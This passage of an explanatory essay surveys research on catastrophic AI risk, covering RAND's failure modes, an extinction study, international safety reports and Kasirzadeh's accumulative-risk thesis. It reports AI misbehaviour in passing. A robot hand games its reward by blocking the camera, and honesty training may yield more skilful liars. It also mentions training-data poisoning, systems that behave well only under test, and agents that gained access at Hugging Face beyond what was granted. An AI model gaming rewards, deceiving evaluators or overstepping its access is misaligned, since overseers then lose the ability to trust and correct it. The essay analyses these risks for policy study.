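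Treating AI as an amplifier also makes the hazards hard to add up. If an AI system gives a false warning of a missile attack and a general responds by launching nuclear missiles, the deaths could count under AI or under nuclear war. A planner who assessed the six hazards separately and added the results would count those deaths twice.

### How RAND expects AI systems to fail

Willis and colleagues list five ways AI adds to catastrophic risk. It can give dangerous information to people who want to do harm, and attackers can manipulate AI systems. The systems are also prone to specification failures, where the objective doesn't capture what people want, and robustness failures, where unfamiliar inputs cause a malfunction. Finally, people may find AI errors hard to detect and correct.

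Willis and colleagues illustrate specification failure with a robot hand that Paul Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 to grab a ball. A person watched through a camera and rewarded the robot for succeeding. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grab and earned the reward. Willis and colleagues see the same problem in attempts to train AI to be honest. An evaluator can punish only the lies they notice, so the training may produce a system that lies more skilfully.

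For robustness, they cite programs that analyse faces. One study found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. More than 80% of the faces in the training data were light-skinned. These errors would occur even if the code were flawless. Researchers have also deliberately corrupted a model by altering only 0.1% of its training data.

RAND's list has no separate heading for a plain coding mistake, such as the reversed sign at OpenAI. From outside, the effect would look much like a specification failure, since the system would competently pursue the wrong goal. The fix is different, because a better objective doesn't help if the code reverses it. An official who worked only from this list might ask a developer what the objective was but forget to ask who had checked the code.

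Their suggested precautions include keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release, and staying able to change a system or return it to an earlier version. The last precaution would have helped with most of the software failures in this report. But they write "not applicable" for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows what form it would take.

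That is hard to reconcile with the rest of their analysis. If AI does its damage mostly through war, disease and failing infrastructure, the preparations they recommend for those disasters, such as stockpiling food and medicine and developing vaccines faster, should help whether or not AI started them. Hospitals and airlines recovered from the CrowdStrike outage because technicians could still reach the machines, and no one needed to predict the exact fault.

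### Whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 a different team at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who led the study, explained its starting point in *Scientific American*'s "Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?" Hundreds of AI researchers had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Vermeer found those two threats more tangible than "AI doom", and his team examined how AI could cause extinction.

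The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three routes to extinction that RAND researchers considered: nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and malicious geoengineering (deliberate damage to the climate). They concluded that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to cause. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they judged pandemics a bigger threat than the other two.

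The team thought a single nuclear winter, the period of cold and darkness that might follow the burning of many cities, would probably leave survivors. Willis and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about existing and foreseeable arsenals, although they thought a country could in principle build weapons that threatened the whole species. A pathogen's effects are harder to bound because it can keep spreading after its release.

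In The Sociable's summary, an AI system could do enormous damage under three conditions:

- It has a harmful goal.
- It has access to critical systems.
- People have given it the power to make decisions.

A coding error could directly supply only the first of these. People would normally grant the other two on purpose, because they found the system useful. A reversed sign in a program that recommends films can't launch a missile, whatever the program's goal. But a system can also get access that nobody granted, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so the second condition protects people only as well as their computer security does.

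Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute how much the first condition rules out, because they expect extinction to come as a side effect of an AI pursuing some other goal. RAND's finding that extinction is hard to achieve is more reassuring about an AI limited to today's economy and tools than about one that can build new industries of its own.

Some readers also took little comfort in the idea that some people might survive a nuclear war started by AI. That is a fair reaction but a weak criticism, since the team had chosen to study extinction and never suggested that smaller disasters were acceptable. A war that killed half of humanity would count as a global catastrophe under the 2022 act, but not as extinction in Vermeer's study. Vermeer concluded that halting AI research isn't the answer and that developers and governments need stronger safety measures and better planning.

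### The international scientific reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a worldwide scientific assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it, with more than 100 experts and an advisory panel that included nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It was published on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The group assessed evidence and made no specific policy recommendations.

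The International AI Safety Report separates risks that are already causing documented harm from risks that are more uncertain but could be severe. Policymakers therefore face what it calls an "evidence dilemma": if they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Waiting for evidence is riskier when people can't undo the harm. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, a regulator can collect cases for a year and then write a better rule. With an irreversible loss of control, conclusive data would arrive too late to use. Deciding whether to wait is easier when tests can produce evidence before any harm occurs, and harder when a system behaves well only because it is being tested.

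The group is also cautious about forecasts of AI's effects on society. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, it attributes the uncertainty to "unpredictable technical breakthroughs, shifting economic conditions and varied institutional responses". Two countries with the same AI systems could see very different results, depending on where people use them and how others react. The group reports that some experts expect new work to replace lost jobs, while others expect widespread AI to cut both employment and wages. Forecasters of transformative AI face the same difficulty when they try to predict what will happen from what a system can do.

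The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda published in July 2026, lists "loss-of-control risk assessment" separately from ordinary testing of AI systems and from the study of their effects on society. Its inclusion suggests that scientists don't yet think they have adequate methods for measuring this risk.

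The same agenda treats the two kinds of error as separate problems. The first is how to define a system's purpose and check that the definition is right, which covers errors such as the objective that leaves out community well-being. The second is verification, or checking whether the finished system works as specified, which covers small coding errors such as the reversed sign.

Governments have less evidence to work from when they turn such concerns into law. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, treat loss of human control as a catastrophic harm alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because they found it uncertain how well various legal measures reduce these dangers, they ran a Delphi study, in which 24 US specialists in AI technology and policy answered questions in rounds and could revise their answers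 after seeing what others said. This is a sensible way to choose between untried measures, but it has the same weakness as the forecasting tournaments, since it collects judgements about events with no track record.

### One fatal error or many smaller harms

RAND's extinction study and most of the classic scenarios focus on a single chain of events that leads to disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that this overlooks another possibility. Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, in which an extremely capable system acts and humanity is soon extinct or unable to recover. In "accumulative" risk, many smaller AI-related harms weaken society over the years until an event that people could once have handled causes an irreversible collapse.

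She compares this with climate change, where each emission is trivial and the total is not. Her explanation follows a disturbance through four stages:

1. Something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. The effects spread to other systems that depend on it.
3. The failures reinforce one another. One system's wrong output becomes another's input, and so on round the loop.
4. Past some threshold the whole network changes abruptly, like a glass that withstands rising pressure until it shatters.

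To illustrate the idea, she imagines the world in 2040. AI-made propaganda has made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everybody, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people no longer trust institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who can't agree on what is true can't organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. These figures and events are invented. In the scenario, an attack triggers the crisis, and AI errors make it worse as it spreads.

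In the decisive scenario, one mistake in one very powerful system is enough to cause the disaster, so preventing that mistake prevents the disaster. In the accumulative scenario, the last error may be quite ordinary, and the AI that contains it may not be very powerful. Fixing that error would only postpone the collapse if everything else stayed as fragile as before. Investigators could trace the final failure to a line of code, as the Ariane 5 board did, and still miss most of what caused the collapse.

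The harm a coding error does depends as much on the circumstances as on the error itself. CrowdStrike's faulty file might have done far more damage if it had been released during a war or a long blackout.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any earlier society, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but economies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a connected world can't recover. Connections also help recovery by carrying vaccines, spare parts and advice.

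Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. She admits that researchers still need to simulate the process and find out what warning signs would come before a threshold. Until they do, her hypothesis describes a possible route without showing how likely it is. It also assumes that people fail to adapt for about 15 years while one part of society after another gets worse. She sees no inherent reason to consider her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, a modest claim given how little evidence supports either.

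The slow route could also end without any collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people gradually handing over decisions to AI until they have no realistic way to take them back. They note that delegation alone doesn't prove this has happened, because people may keep the right to overrule the system, the option to replace it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh suggests central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of the most advanced systems and an agreed emergency response. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies to watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for trouble spreading between banks. She thinks governments need both, and worries that they divide the subject into separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks, with nobody responsible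 for harms that build up across them. The EU's AI Act, which she places in a tradition of scoring activities as high, medium or low risk, could miss such a build-up if each activity looked acceptable by itself.

### Whether extreme scenarios crowd out present harms

Willis and colleagues quote several critics who think officials shouldn't spend their time on extinction at all. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote the study of face-analysis errors, argues that AI systems already hurting people are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real". The editors of *Nature* compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from harm AI is doing now. Another critic argued that policymakers could in theory deal with both but in practice have limited time, money and political support.

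Part of the disagreement is moral. Someone who adds up expected lives, as in the funder's calculation, may put an unlikely disaster ahead of present harms. Others think a government has special duties to the people it governs now, above all the vulnerable, and that it is wrong to treat them as a means to a better distant future. Willis and colleagues looked for measures that both sides could support, without trying to settle the disagreement. One example is helping communities become healthier and more resilient, which is useful in an ordinary flood as well as in a global catastrophe. They also suggest that policymakers check whether work on extreme risks is hindering policies against current harms.

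Kasirzadeh goes further and rejects the choice. She argues that if disinformation, insecure devices and lost trust could add up to a catastrophe, reducing them is work on existential risk. Her argument gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about present harms, but it may not satisfy Buolamwini. A man arrested by police because a program confused his face with someone else's deserves an answer even if such mistakes could never bring down a civilisation. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, so a government that funded work only on the harms that do would still neglect some of the people the critics want to protect.

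The crowding-out objection also depends on the factual claim that attention to extreme risks reduces action on present ones, which neither side has tested here. Some measures address both. A developer that can withdraw a faulty model within minutes can stop one that misidentifies suspects or an agent that has started to break into other companies' computers. Other measures compete for staff time, since an inspector who spends a month testing whether a model can escape its sandbox can't spend that month checking whether a welfare office's software wrongly refuses claims.
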